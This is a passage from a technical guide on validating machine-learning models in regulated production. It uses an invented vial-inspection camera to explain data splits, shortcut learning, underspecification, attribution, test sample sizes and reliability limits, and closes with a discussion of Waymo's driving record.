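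> On 12 January, before training began, we assigned whole batches to the three sets. The five test batches contain 1,000 vials. We compared the numbers etched on the vials and found none in more than one set. The two engineers who trained the model had no access to the test folder, and the folder's log starts on the day of the first photograph. We ran the test once, on 9 March. We have attached the split code and the lists of vials.

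The question about missing values, outliers and unusable data often gets an answer like this:

> We removed outliers and unusable images in accordance with our data quality procedure.

A reviewer cannot tell from this how many vials disappeared, or whether the line treats similar vials in the same way. A stronger answer would be:

> We set the sharpness limit on 3 March, using validation photographs only. The production line applies the same limit and sends any vial whose photographs fall below it, or that has fewer than ten photographs, to an inspector. We never fill in a missing photograph. In the test, the rule removed 40 of 1,000 vials, 12 of them defective. The camera caught 279 of the other 288 defective vials. Without the rule, it would have caught 282 of all 300, which is below our criterion, so the line stops if the sharpness check fails. We kept the raw photographs of the 40 removed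 vials.

This answer includes an unfavourable result, which shows why the rule matters. The reviewer can look at the 40 vials, read the limit from the line's settings, and switch off the sharpness check to see whether the line stops.

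## Questions about the model's structural assumptions

A structural assumption is something about the process or data that must hold for a model's output to be valid. A test on clean, properly separated data measures how well the model works while these assumptions hold. The model in the invented vial camera, for example, relies on having ten photographs of every vial because every vial in training had ten. Developers often don't write such assumptions down, and the software may give no error message when one fails.

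### Six assumptions and how to question them

Schweighofer and colleagues attach a condition to test scores: the examples must be independent and come from one unchanging process. This condition combines the assumptions that the samples are independent, the process is stationary, and the relation between input and answer is stable. Most models in a working plant rely on at least three more assumptions.

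| Assumption | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Samples are independent | How many separate batches, machines or causes produced the test examples? |
| The process is stationary, so inputs keep arising in the same way and proportions | What has changed on the line since the plant collected the data? |
| The relation between input and answer is stable | Could the same photograph deserve a different decision next year? |
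| Every sensor present in training is present in use | What does the model output when someone disconnects each sensor in turn? |
| The model interpolates between known examples and does not extrapolate beyond them | Which combinations of conditions never occur in the training data? |
| The model's outputs do not alter its future inputs | What do people or machines do because of an output, and how does that change later data? |

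Test examples that share a cause carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose the vial plant's 300 defective test vials come from ten batches, 30 from each. If one worn part cracked all 30 vials in a batch, the camera may catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent examples as:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of examples, m is the number per batch, and ρ measures how alike the results within a batch are. A ρ of 0 means they are no more alike than results from different batches, and a ρ of 1 means they are identical. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 300 vials provide about as much information as 77 independent ones (300 / 3.9).

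Showing that a process is stationary takes different evidence from showing that the relation between inputs and labels is stable. If a new glass supplier changes the look of the vials, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, and the plant can detect this in the photographs. If the quality department decides that a scuff it used to tolerate now counts as a defect, p(y | x) changes. The photographs stay the same, so no check on them would reveal this change, and the plant has to relabel old photographs under the new rule and score the model again.

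An input can also disappear without any sensor failing. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. In use, the model would help make that judgement, so the ink would not yet be there.

Extrapolation is easy to overlook when each input stays within its own range. A reactor might have run between 60 and 80 °C and between 1 and 5 bar during data collection, always with high pressure at high temperature. A reading of 80 °C at 1 bar would then pass both range checks, even though the data contain no example like it. Team-NB and IG-NB ask how the manufacturer determined the boundaries of safe operation and whether it assessed operation outside them. A list of minimum and maximum values is a weak answer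 if the inputs normally move together.

### When outputs change later inputs

The notified bodies' questionnaire has a separate item on performative prediction, in which predictions change the outcomes they predict. Team-NB and IG-NB advise manufacturers to describe the possible effects, for instance in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and to watch for changes in the data. If necessary, they say, manufacturers should keep an unaffected control group for comparison, and then choose a different model or retrain the existing one.

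When a model warns of a pump failure and the plant replaces a bearing, the pump may keep running, and the records then show a warning with no failure after it. If engineers retrain the model on many such records, it may learn that the vibration before the warning was harmless. A control group would consist of pumps that the plant leaves alone after a warning, but leaving them alone is acceptable only where a failure would do little damage.

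The vial plant cannot let suspect vials reach patients to create a control group, but its laboratory can examine a random sample of the vials that the camera accepts. If the laboratory examines only rejected vials, the next training set will contain none of the defects that the camera missed.

In process control, feedback affects the training data before anyone installs a model. Most plants already have a controller that adjusts a heater or valve to keep a measurement on target, and engineers train the new model on records made while that controller was running. In a hypothetical tank, each extra percentage point of heater power raises the temperature by 2 °C, and the existing controller adds one point of power for every degree below target. The table shows where the tank settles for different temperatures of incoming liquid.

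| Effect of the incoming liquid alone | Controller's change in power | Recorded temperature relative to target |
|---|---|---|
| −6 °C | +2 points | −2 °C |
| −3 °C | +1 point | −1 °C |
| 0 °C | 0 | 0 °C |
| +3 °C | −1 point | +1 °C |

In these records, more power always goes with a lower temperature. A model trained on them would learn that each extra point of power cools the tank by 1 °C, when the extra power actually warms it by 2 °C. The model would still score well on test data from the same period. If the plant used it to control the heater, it would turn the power down when the tank needed warming.

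Adding a sensor for the incoming liquid would not solve the problem. The controller always changes the power in proportion to the liquid's effect, so engineers cannot separate the effects of the power and the liquid using the records. They need to sometimes change the power for reasons unrelated to the temperature, for example by adding small random steps within safe limits. An auditor can ask when they did this and how large the steps were.

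### Shortcut learning

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on an easy cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the answer. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations, which can exist in the data without the model using them. Even if someone can tell from a model's internal values which hospital took an X-ray, that does not prove that the model's diagnosis depends on the hospital.

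The best-known demonstration is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), which copied the method of several published models that detected the disease in chest X-rays. The team took 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital and 408 positive ones from a public collection that included figures cut from scientific articles, so any difference between the two sources also separated positive X-rays from negative ones. The models did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from a Spanish region. Models trained on the Spanish data instead also did worse on outside X-rays, even though the positive and negative X-rays in that data came from more similar sources.

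DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to find which parts of each X-ray most influenced the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The team then swapped these letters between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million and divided the odds for the positive patient by about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of them raised the negative patient's odds more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive patient's odds as much.

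The same problem could affect the hypothetical vial camera. Suppose the plant has few real defects, so it buys a kit of defective vials for training and testing. All the kit vials have blue caps, while vials from the line have grey ones. The engineers test the camera on separate kit batches, and it catches 99% of the defective vials. The camera could achieve this by detecting blue caps instead of defects, and splitting by batch would not reveal it because every defective vial in both sets has a blue cap.

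Exchanging the caps reveals the shortcut. Staff put blue caps on 100 good vials and grey caps on 100 defective ones, and compare them with 100 of each that keep their usual colour. These results are invented:

| Vials | Rejected with a blue cap | Rejected with a grey cap |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 94 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Defective | 99 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

Defective vials on the real line have grey caps, so the relevant figure is 31%. The plant should also replace some blue caps with new blue ones, to check whether handling the caps changes the result.

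### Underspecification

Shortcuts of this kind come from a flaw in the data, so models trained on the same data tend to share them. D'Amour and colleagues studied a different problem, underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that have equally good test scores but behave differently elsewhere.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition models with the same data and software. The models differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test set, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test set barely predicted which models would be most accurate on the pixelated images.

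The same team trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random seed, and tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The models' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of test images from that camera did not easily explain the difference. Two of the models were nearly identical in how well their predicted probabilities matched real outcomes on the four familiar cameras, but clearly different on the fifth.

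Underspecification can arise even when a model's equations are correct. A standard epidemic model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Yet at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once under the first pair of values and less than 5% under the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated outbreaks, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure.

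An auditor can therefore ask the vial plant to train the model five or ten times with different seeds and compare how the versions perform under an old lamp. If every version fails in the same way, the training data or the set-up are probably at fault. If only some versions fail, the data do not determine how the model handles old lamps. The plant may choose the version that does best, but it then needs to test that version on fresh vials.

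### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts occur beyond COVID-19 and in more than one kind of model, and that adding data does not necessarily help. In the invented vial example, another thousand kit vials with blue caps would only strengthen the shortcut.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several remedies on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans. How much models relied on a shortcut depended on how strongly the cue correlated with the answer in training. One remedy rebalanced the data by repeating examples that break the pattern, and another trained the model to keep information about the cue separate from information about the disease. The best models combined the two. Rebalancing needs at least some examples that break the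 pattern, so the vial plant would first have to obtain defective vials with grey caps.

Making a model ignore a cue can improve its results, but it can also make the model miss real differences. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports results for ScanGen, a method that aligns a model's internal values for the same specimen on different scanners. For a model that predicts the status of the cancer-related gene EGFR, the accuracy score rose from 0.738 to 0.768, and variation between scanners fell from 0.389 to 0.121. The paper also warns that this approach can suppress legitimate differences. For example, if the vial engineers train their model to ignore brightness so that an ageing lamp doesn't affect it, the model may also stop detecting cloudy medicine.

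*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) calls it impractical to track every possible cue, partly because hospitals record image details inconsistently. People also cannot see some cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which models predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, although experts could not see any sign of it.

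### Evidence that developers offer

In section 8 of the draft Annex 22, PIC/S asks for a record of the features in the test data that contributed to each decision, such as a rejection. Where applicable, manufacturers should use heat maps or feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share of the output. PIC/S names two such techniques, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complex one around a single case, and SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Approving the test results must include reviewing the features, to an extent that depends on the risk.

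An attribution always compares the input with some reference, and the choice of reference can reverse the result. The two-pixel model from the discussion of formal proofs computes the score s = 3a − 2b + 0.1, so a cracked vial with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5 scores 0.3. Compared with a reference vial where a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, pixel a adds 0.9 to the score and pixel b subtracts 0.2. If the reference vial instead has a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, pixel a contributes nothing and pixel b adds 0.2. Both calculations are correct, so the record should state which reference was used. DeGrave and colleagues averaged over many reference X-rays and checked that a different set gave similar maps.

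**Ablation** means removing part of the input or model and measuring the effect. The vial engineers might cover the cap with a grey rectangle in every photograph. If sensitivity drops, the model may have relied on the cap, or the unfamiliar rectangle may itself have affected the result. Covering other areas of the same size helps distinguish these explanations. An unchanged score doesn't prove that the model ignores the cap. If the kit photographs also have a darker background, the model can recognise the kit from either the cap or the background, so removing only one makes no difference.

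Team-NB and IG-NB, which represent notified bodies, also ask manufacturers why they did not use a **simpler model** that people can interpret more easily. A simpler model can still learn the same shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues tried a smaller neural network and a logistic regression, and both lost just as much performance on outside X-rays.

Simple models are more useful for finding out whether a shortcut exists. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to separate positive from negative X-rays by sharpness or contrast alone. They succeeded on one public COVID-19 dataset and failed on three curated by medical professionals. The vial plant could train a small model on pictures of the caps alone. If this model separates good vials from defective ones whose caps and stoppers are sound, the data contain a shortcut. Swapping the caps will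 then show whether the main model uses it.

**Physical constraints** rule out impossible answers. Suppose a second model on the vial line estimates how much medicine goes into vials and how much is wasted. The filling tank receives 100 kg an hour and its contents grow by 2 kg an hour, so 98 kg must leave each hour. This mass balance excludes an estimate of 97 kg in vials and 4 kg of waste, but it allows both 97 + 1 and 90 + 8. It also assumes that the tank has no leaks. If 3 kg an hour leaks out, only 95 kg reaches the vials and the waste drain, but the constraint still forces the model's estimates to add up to 98 kg.

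Engineers can build in the balance by calculating waste as 98 minus the amount in vials, in which case it always holds. Alternatively, they can add a penalty during training:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × (inflow − outflow − accumulation)²

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a violation. A penalty discourages violations only on the training examples, so the model may still break the balance under new conditions. An auditor should ask which method the engineers used and, if it was a penalty, request test results from outside the training range.

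A constraint that always holds may still not settle the important question. Both epidemic forecasts keep the total population constant, but their peaks are far apart. Epidemiologists narrow the range with outside data, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious. Physical constraints are most useful for models of flows, temperatures and reactions. They add little for the vial camera, because no conservation law relates a photograph of a vial to whether the vial is cracked.

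### "The model attends to the right features, so it will generalise"

Developers often present heat maps with this argument. It depends on five premises, each of which can fail.

1. *The map correctly identifies what influenced the output.* The choice of reference can change the map, as in the two-pixel example. A reviewer can also ask the engineers to replace the trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If it hardly changes, it mostly traces the outlines in the photograph.
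2. *The map shows every kind of feature that mattered.* Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined a model that finds faulty products by comparing their images with those of good ones. Its heat maps mostly marked the real defects, though some of the score came from the background. When the researchers changed the resizing software to a smoother method, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The model had relied partly on very fine detail, which the new software removed.
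3. *A person can judge whether a marked feature is legitimate.* Some cues are invisible to people. Others lie next to a real defect. If the map marks the top of a vial, the model may have found a badly seated stopper or a blue cap.
4. *The maps under review represent the other cases.* Every model in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) was right for the wrong reasons at least some of the time. Twenty convincing maps therefore prove little about thousands of other decisions, especially if the developer chose them.
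5. *A model that uses the right features keeps working when conditions change.* The vial model may recognise cracks by the way they reflect the lamp. That is a real property of cracks, but a new lamp at a different angle could remove the reflection.

Defenders of attribution have good replies. DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should require attribution before they use such models, because a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, they found that models could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. Kauffmann and colleagues explained their inspection model's output by level of detail as well as by position, which revealed the weakness that ordinary heat maps had left unclear. Their method also doesn't need a list of suspected cues.

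These replies support using attribution to find problems, but they do not show that an acceptable map proves a model sound. If a map marks the blue cap, the vial plant has a specific reason to exchange the caps, but it still needs to exchange them if the map marks only cracks. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* likewise recommends changing the suspected cue while keeping the medical content the same. The draft Annex 22 requires a review of the features but no such experiment, so a plant could satisfy section 8 with maps alone.

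Team-NB and IG-NB ask to what extent a device's results rest on causal relationships, and add "explainable AI" in brackets. It is easy to confuse explaining a model's output with showing that the output rests on such relationships. An attribution describes what caused the model's output, and a blue cap can cause the model to reject an item even when the cap has nothing to do with the crack.

### The assumptions register

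In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a written contract for each learned component in vehicles, drones and robots. It states the conditions that the component needs, such as sensor quality and response time, and the properties its outputs should have. If a condition fails, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of passing on a doubtful answer. The proposal is a research agenda and has no trial behind it yet, but a plant can apply the idea with a simple table. This register is for the invented vial line:

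| Assumption | Why the plant believes it | How the plant tests it | What signals failure | What then happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches fail independently | Each batch has its own glass and machine set-up | Compare missed defects by batch and cause | One cause explains most misses | Engineers recalculate the margin of error and collect more batches |
| Lamp and glass stay as tested | Maintenance schedule and supply contract | Photograph the same reference vials every shift | Brightness or sharpness leaves its limits | The line stops |
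| The definition of a defect is stable | The quality department controls it | Relabel 200 old photographs each year | New labels differ from old ones | The plant retests the model with the new labels |
| Ten photographs arrive per vial | The camera fires at ten fixed angles | Delete photographs during a trial | The software counts fewer than ten | An inspector checks the vial |
| All vials fall within the tested range | The line runs only three products | Test the smallest and largest vials under the oldest lamp | A new product code | The software blocks the camera until the plant has tested it |
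| Outputs do not distort later data | The laboratory also samples accepted vials | Trace where each training photograph came from | New training data contain only rejected vials | Engineers add the sampled vials before retraining |
| Decisions do not depend on the cap | The engineers rebalanced the training data | Exchange caps between good and defective vials | None during operation | The plant repeats the exchange before it uses a new cap or kit |

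Each row corresponds to an assumption in the safety case, and a named person should be responsible for it. Auditors should pay the most attention to the fourth column. They can trigger a signal on purpose, for example by covering the lens for one photograph, and check whether the vial goes to an inspector. Tests on shifted data should measure how well the model performs once an assumption has failed, and the signals also need monitoring after release.

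The last row has no signal because a camera that relies on the cap would accept most defective vials, while the photographs would look normal and the number of rejected vials would be low, as it is on a good day. The plant should write "none" in such a cell instead of leaving it blank, so that a reviewer knows the line depends entirely on the test before release and the laboratory's samples of accepted vials.

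## How much test evidence is enough

An acceptance criterion applies to examples the model has not yet seen, while a test score measures performance only on the examples in the test. A model that falls slightly short of the criterion can still score well on a small test by luck. A score therefore demonstrates that a model meets the criterion only if the organisation also states how likely a model that falls short would be to score as well.

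Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a model that must be right at least 90% of the time and scores 94% in a test. They start from the assumption that the developer hopes to reject, namely that the true accuracy is no higher than 90%. They then calculate a p-value, the probability that a model with exactly 90% accuracy would score at least this well:

p-value = Σ C(n, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ

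Here n is the number of test examples, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them, and the sum runs from the observed number of right answers up to n.

| Test examples | Right answers | Score | p-value | Lower limit for true accuracy, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 94% | 0.117 | 88.5% |
| 200 | 188 | 94% | 0.032 | 90.4% |

With the usual limit of 0.05, the model fails the smaller test and passes the larger one with the same score. The smaller test has only 100 examples, which is too few to distinguish a good model from one that scored well by chance, so failing it doesn't show that the model is bad.

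The invented vial camera has the same problem. It rejected 291 of 300 defective vials, or 97%, against a criterion of 95%. A camera that catches exactly 95% would miss nine or fewer of 300 vials about 6.5% of the time, so the result narrowly fails. With eight misses, that probability would be 3.4% and the camera would pass. When one vial decides the result, engineers may be tempted to test another 20 and recalculate. Repeating this until the camera passes would make it more likely to pass by chance, so the plant has to set the number of vials before testing.

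### Tests without a single miss

The smallest possible test is one in which the camera misses nothing. If p is the share of defective vials that the camera misses, the chance that it catches n independent vials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a catch rate above 95% with 95% confidence, the plant needs a test that a camera with p = 0.05 would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

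The plant therefore needs to test 59 defective vials without a miss. To show a catch rate above 99%, it needs 299. Dividing 3 by the maximum acceptable miss rate gives a quick approximation, which is about 3,000 vials for a catch rate of 99.9%.

A test this small fails many good cameras. The table compares it with a test of 300 vials that allows up to eight misses.

| True catch rate | Chance of passing with 59 vials and no misses | Chance of passing with 300 vials and up to 8 misses |
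|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 3% |
| 97% | 17% | 45% |
| 98% | 30% | 85% |
| 99% | 55% | over 99% |

Both tests protect patients about equally well from a camera that catches only 95%, but a camera that catches 98% or 99% is much more likely to pass the larger one. A plant can also use a test between these two sizes, allowing one miss in 93 vials or two in 124, provided it chooses the rule in advance. An auditor who sees exactly 59 vials and no misses should ask how many earlier attempts there were, because even a camera that catches 99% fails this test almost half the time.

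All these numbers assume independent vials, so a plant whose defects come in clusters needs correspondingly more.

### One test for each subgroup

The National Academies explain that an overall score can hide weak subgroups because statistical learning keeps the total error low by accepting more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. In its draft Annex 22, PIC/S asks for enough test data in each subgroup to give adequate statistical confidence, but it sets no figure. The table shows how quickly the number of defective vials needed for the test grows if the camera may miss none. The last column includes a correction for multiple tests, explained below.

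| Subgroups | Claimed catch rate | Vials at 95% confidence per subgroup | Vials with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 59 | 59 |
| 3 | 95% | 177 | 240 |
| 60 | 95% | 3,540 | 8,340 |
| 3 | 99% | 897 | 1,224 |
| 60 | 99% | 17,940 | 42,360 |

Collecting the vials can take longer than building the model. If the line produces ten cracked vials a day and the plant finds them all, it would have 59 in six days. If the cracks are evenly spread across 20 combinations of glass supplier and product, collecting 59 for each combination would take about four months, and collecting 299 for each would take about 20 months. This is a practical reason to choose few subgroups.

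If each test has a 5% chance of passing a model that should fail, 20 independent tests have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of producing at least one false pass. The Bonferroni correction adjusts for these multiple comparisons by dividing the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests may have at most a 0.05/20 = 0.25% chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass then stays at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that the correction becomes too strict when there are many tests.

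A plant needs the correction if its engineers train 20 versions of the model and install any version that passes, because one lucky pass is enough to get a bad model installed. The correction is not strictly necessary if the camera must pass in every subgroup before the plant installs it, because a camera that is weak on cracks has at most a 5% chance of passing the crack test, however many other tests there are. TÜV AUSTRIA nevertheless requires an overall error limit across all performance requirements, which helps if the plant later drops a failed subgroup from the operating domain and relies on the results for the rest.

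Requiring a pass in every subgroup makes a good camera more likely to fail overall. If it has an 85% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 61% chance of passing all three. The plant can improve those odds by testing more vials or using a better camera.

### Repeated tests and wrong labels

A test set loses value each time the engineers learn something from it. Suppose the vial camera misses 15 of 300 defective vials, and the engineers study those 15 and adjust the model until it catches eight of them. The camera now comfortably passes with 293 of 300, but it may do no better than before on new vials, because the engineers have in effect used the test set for training. Keeping the photographs secret and telling the engineers only the score slows this but doesn't stop it, because they can still keep whichever changes raise the score.

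A plant that expects to need a second attempt can set aside two separate collections of defective vials in advance and allow a 2.5% chance of error in each attempt. This raises the minimum number of vials that must be tested without a miss from 59 to 72 per attempt. An auditor can then accept a pass on the second attempt as valid, provided the plant also reports the first.

A larger test doesn't correct for wrong labels. If 2% of the vials labelled "defective" are sound, a perfect camera will accept them and score 98%. Testing 30,000 vials instead of 300 would only measure that incorrect score more precisely. In a test that allows no misses, one such vial would fail a perfect camera. The share of wrong labels therefore has to be well below the error rate the plant wants to demonstrate.

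Checking only the camera's apparent mistakes inflates its score. Suppose experts re-examine the nine missed vials from the March test and find that two are sound. The score becomes 291 of 298, which changes a narrow failure to a pass. The correction may be right, but the same experts should also re-examine a random sample of the vials on which the camera and the labels agreed, in case both were wrong.

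### Comparing the model with the process it replaces

To meet the "No decrease" rule in the draft Annex 22, the vial plant must know how well its inspectors perform. Production records do not show this, because they count the vials inspectors rejected but not the defective vials inspectors missed.

The plant can measure the inspectors' catch rate by secretly adding numbered defective vials to ordinary shifts and counting how many the inspectors remove. A separate exam would be easier to organise, but inspectors may look harder when they know they are being tested. They may also stay more alert when one vial in ten is defective than on the real line, where one in 500 is. The plant needs a reliable way to retrieve the added vials that the inspectors miss.

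If the inspectors catch 190 of 200 added vials, their measured catch rate is 95%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97.6%. A 95% criterion would be too low if they actually catch 97%. The plant can add more vials to narrow the range, or set the criterion near the top of the range.

Sending the same vials past both the inspectors and the camera gives a more sensitive comparison. In this invented result, 400 defective vials went through both:

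| | Inspectors caught it | Inspectors missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera caught it** | 368 | 20 |
| **Camera missed it** | 8 | 4 |

The camera caught 388 vials and the inspectors caught 376. Only the 28 vials that one caught and the other missed help to show which is better. The camera caught 20 of these and the inspectors caught 8. If the two were equally good, each of the 28 would be as likely to be caught by one as by the other, and the camera would catch 20 or more of them less than 2% of the time. The plant can therefore conclude that the camera catches more defects of the kinds in the test.

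A camera exactly as good as the inspectors would pass such a test only about 5% of the time, by chance. The plant can either install a camera that is clearly better or agree in advance to tolerate a small shortfall, justified by its effect on patients. The wording "at least as high" leaves little room for the second option. The draft does allow different criteria for different subgroups, so the plant can demand more than the human standard for cracks. It should also compare how many good vials the camera and the inspectors reject, which is easy because good vials are plentiful.

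### Why testing cannot rule out rare disasters

The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, which makes very low rates impractical to demonstrate by testing. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For the airliner standard of one critical failure in a billion flight hours, the 3/p approximation gives three billion hours of testing without a failure. Ten thousand copies running continuously would need 34 years, and if the software changed during that time, the earlier hours might no longer count.

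Redundancy can reduce the testing needed if the checks fail independently. Suppose the vial camera misses 1% of cracked vials and a leak test further down the line also misses 1%. If their misses are independent, only one cracked vial in 10,000 gets past both, and the plant can demonstrate each 1% rate with 299 cracked vials. But hairline cracks may be hard for both to find, and in the worst case they miss the same vials and one in 100 gets through. To demonstrate the combined rate directly, the plant would need almost 30,000 cracked vials. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several independently written programs in parallel. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had shown in a 1986 experiment that such programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict.

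In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined whether other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record with similar products, could make up for the limits of testing. They found that combining several kinds of evidence lets engineers justify a higher level of reliability, but nowhere near enough for the most demanding systems. Designers can instead give the software a job that needs only modest, measurable reliability and use simpler equipment to prevent a disaster.

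Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

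**Conservative Bayesian inference**, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues introduced in 2011, is a partial answer. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, and few could defend their choices. With the conservative method, they need to justify much less, such as 90% confidence that a shutdown system has no critical fault. The method then assigns the remaining 10% to whichever failure rates make the prediction worst.

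Suppose the system has worked on 1,000 occasions without a failure. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown itself, and one that almost never causes a failure hardly matters. The worst case is a fault that causes about one failure in 1,000 uses. It had a 37% chance of staying hidden, so the probability that it exists falls from 10% to:

(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) = 3.9%

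The chance of failure on the next occasion is therefore at most about 3.9% of 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 25,000. Without the initial confidence, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000 by a standard rule of thumb.

The improvement comes entirely from the initial 90%, which assessors must justify with evidence other than the test, such as a proof or an analysis of the code. They could plausibly do this for a short program that closes a valve. Few engineers could defend the same belief about a large neural network, and a single failure refutes it. The vial camera has already missed nine vials, so its plant cannot use this form of the argument.

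### What Waymo's driving record shows

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction is 95%. These figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot explain so large a difference, even though three is a small count. The upper end of the 95% range for a count of three is about nine crashes, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85%.

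An independent study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It finds 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes when counting all those a person would normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge which crashes to count, because companies report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. Across several companies' automated cars, only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

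On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

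The crash record and the ban do not contradict each other, because they concern different claims:

- **Domain.** Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where the company says it still has too few miles. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence about a closed lane on Route 101.
- **Metric.** The record counts crashes. A car that drives into a construction site and hits nobody adds a mile to the total and no crash, although workers were in danger.
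- **Independence.** Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake. The closure fooled three of them, whereas three human drivers would have been more likely to react differently.
- **Version.** Waymo pools miles from many software releases to get enough data. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult.

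The failed repair is the most troubling part of the case. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, and Waymo made corrections before gradually resuming freeway rides from late July. Whatever tests it ran on those corrections did not predict what happened in November. Under the state's conditions, Waymo must now show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If it staged 299 independent and realistic closures and its cars entered none, it could claim a success rate above 99% with 95% confidence. A fleet that met 1,000 closures a week might still enter up to ten of them, so the regulator would have to decide whether 99% was enough.

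The record also does not yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate for human drivers, 271 million miles would involve about three deaths, so even zero deaths over that distance would be only just enough to count as evidence of a lower rate. Waymo says it has too few miles to make a separate claim about fatalities. It bases its decision to release new software on a safety case, then uses the crash record to check whether that process worked. This is sensible, because crash data come too late to protect the people on the road while the data are being collected.

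### Matching the evidence to the risk

Regulators can't demand 299 examples for every claim about every model. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft framework, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, under which the evidence required increases with the risk. It covers AI that produces information about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality, including in manufacturing, so it is more relevant to the vial plant than the agency's guidance on medical devices is.

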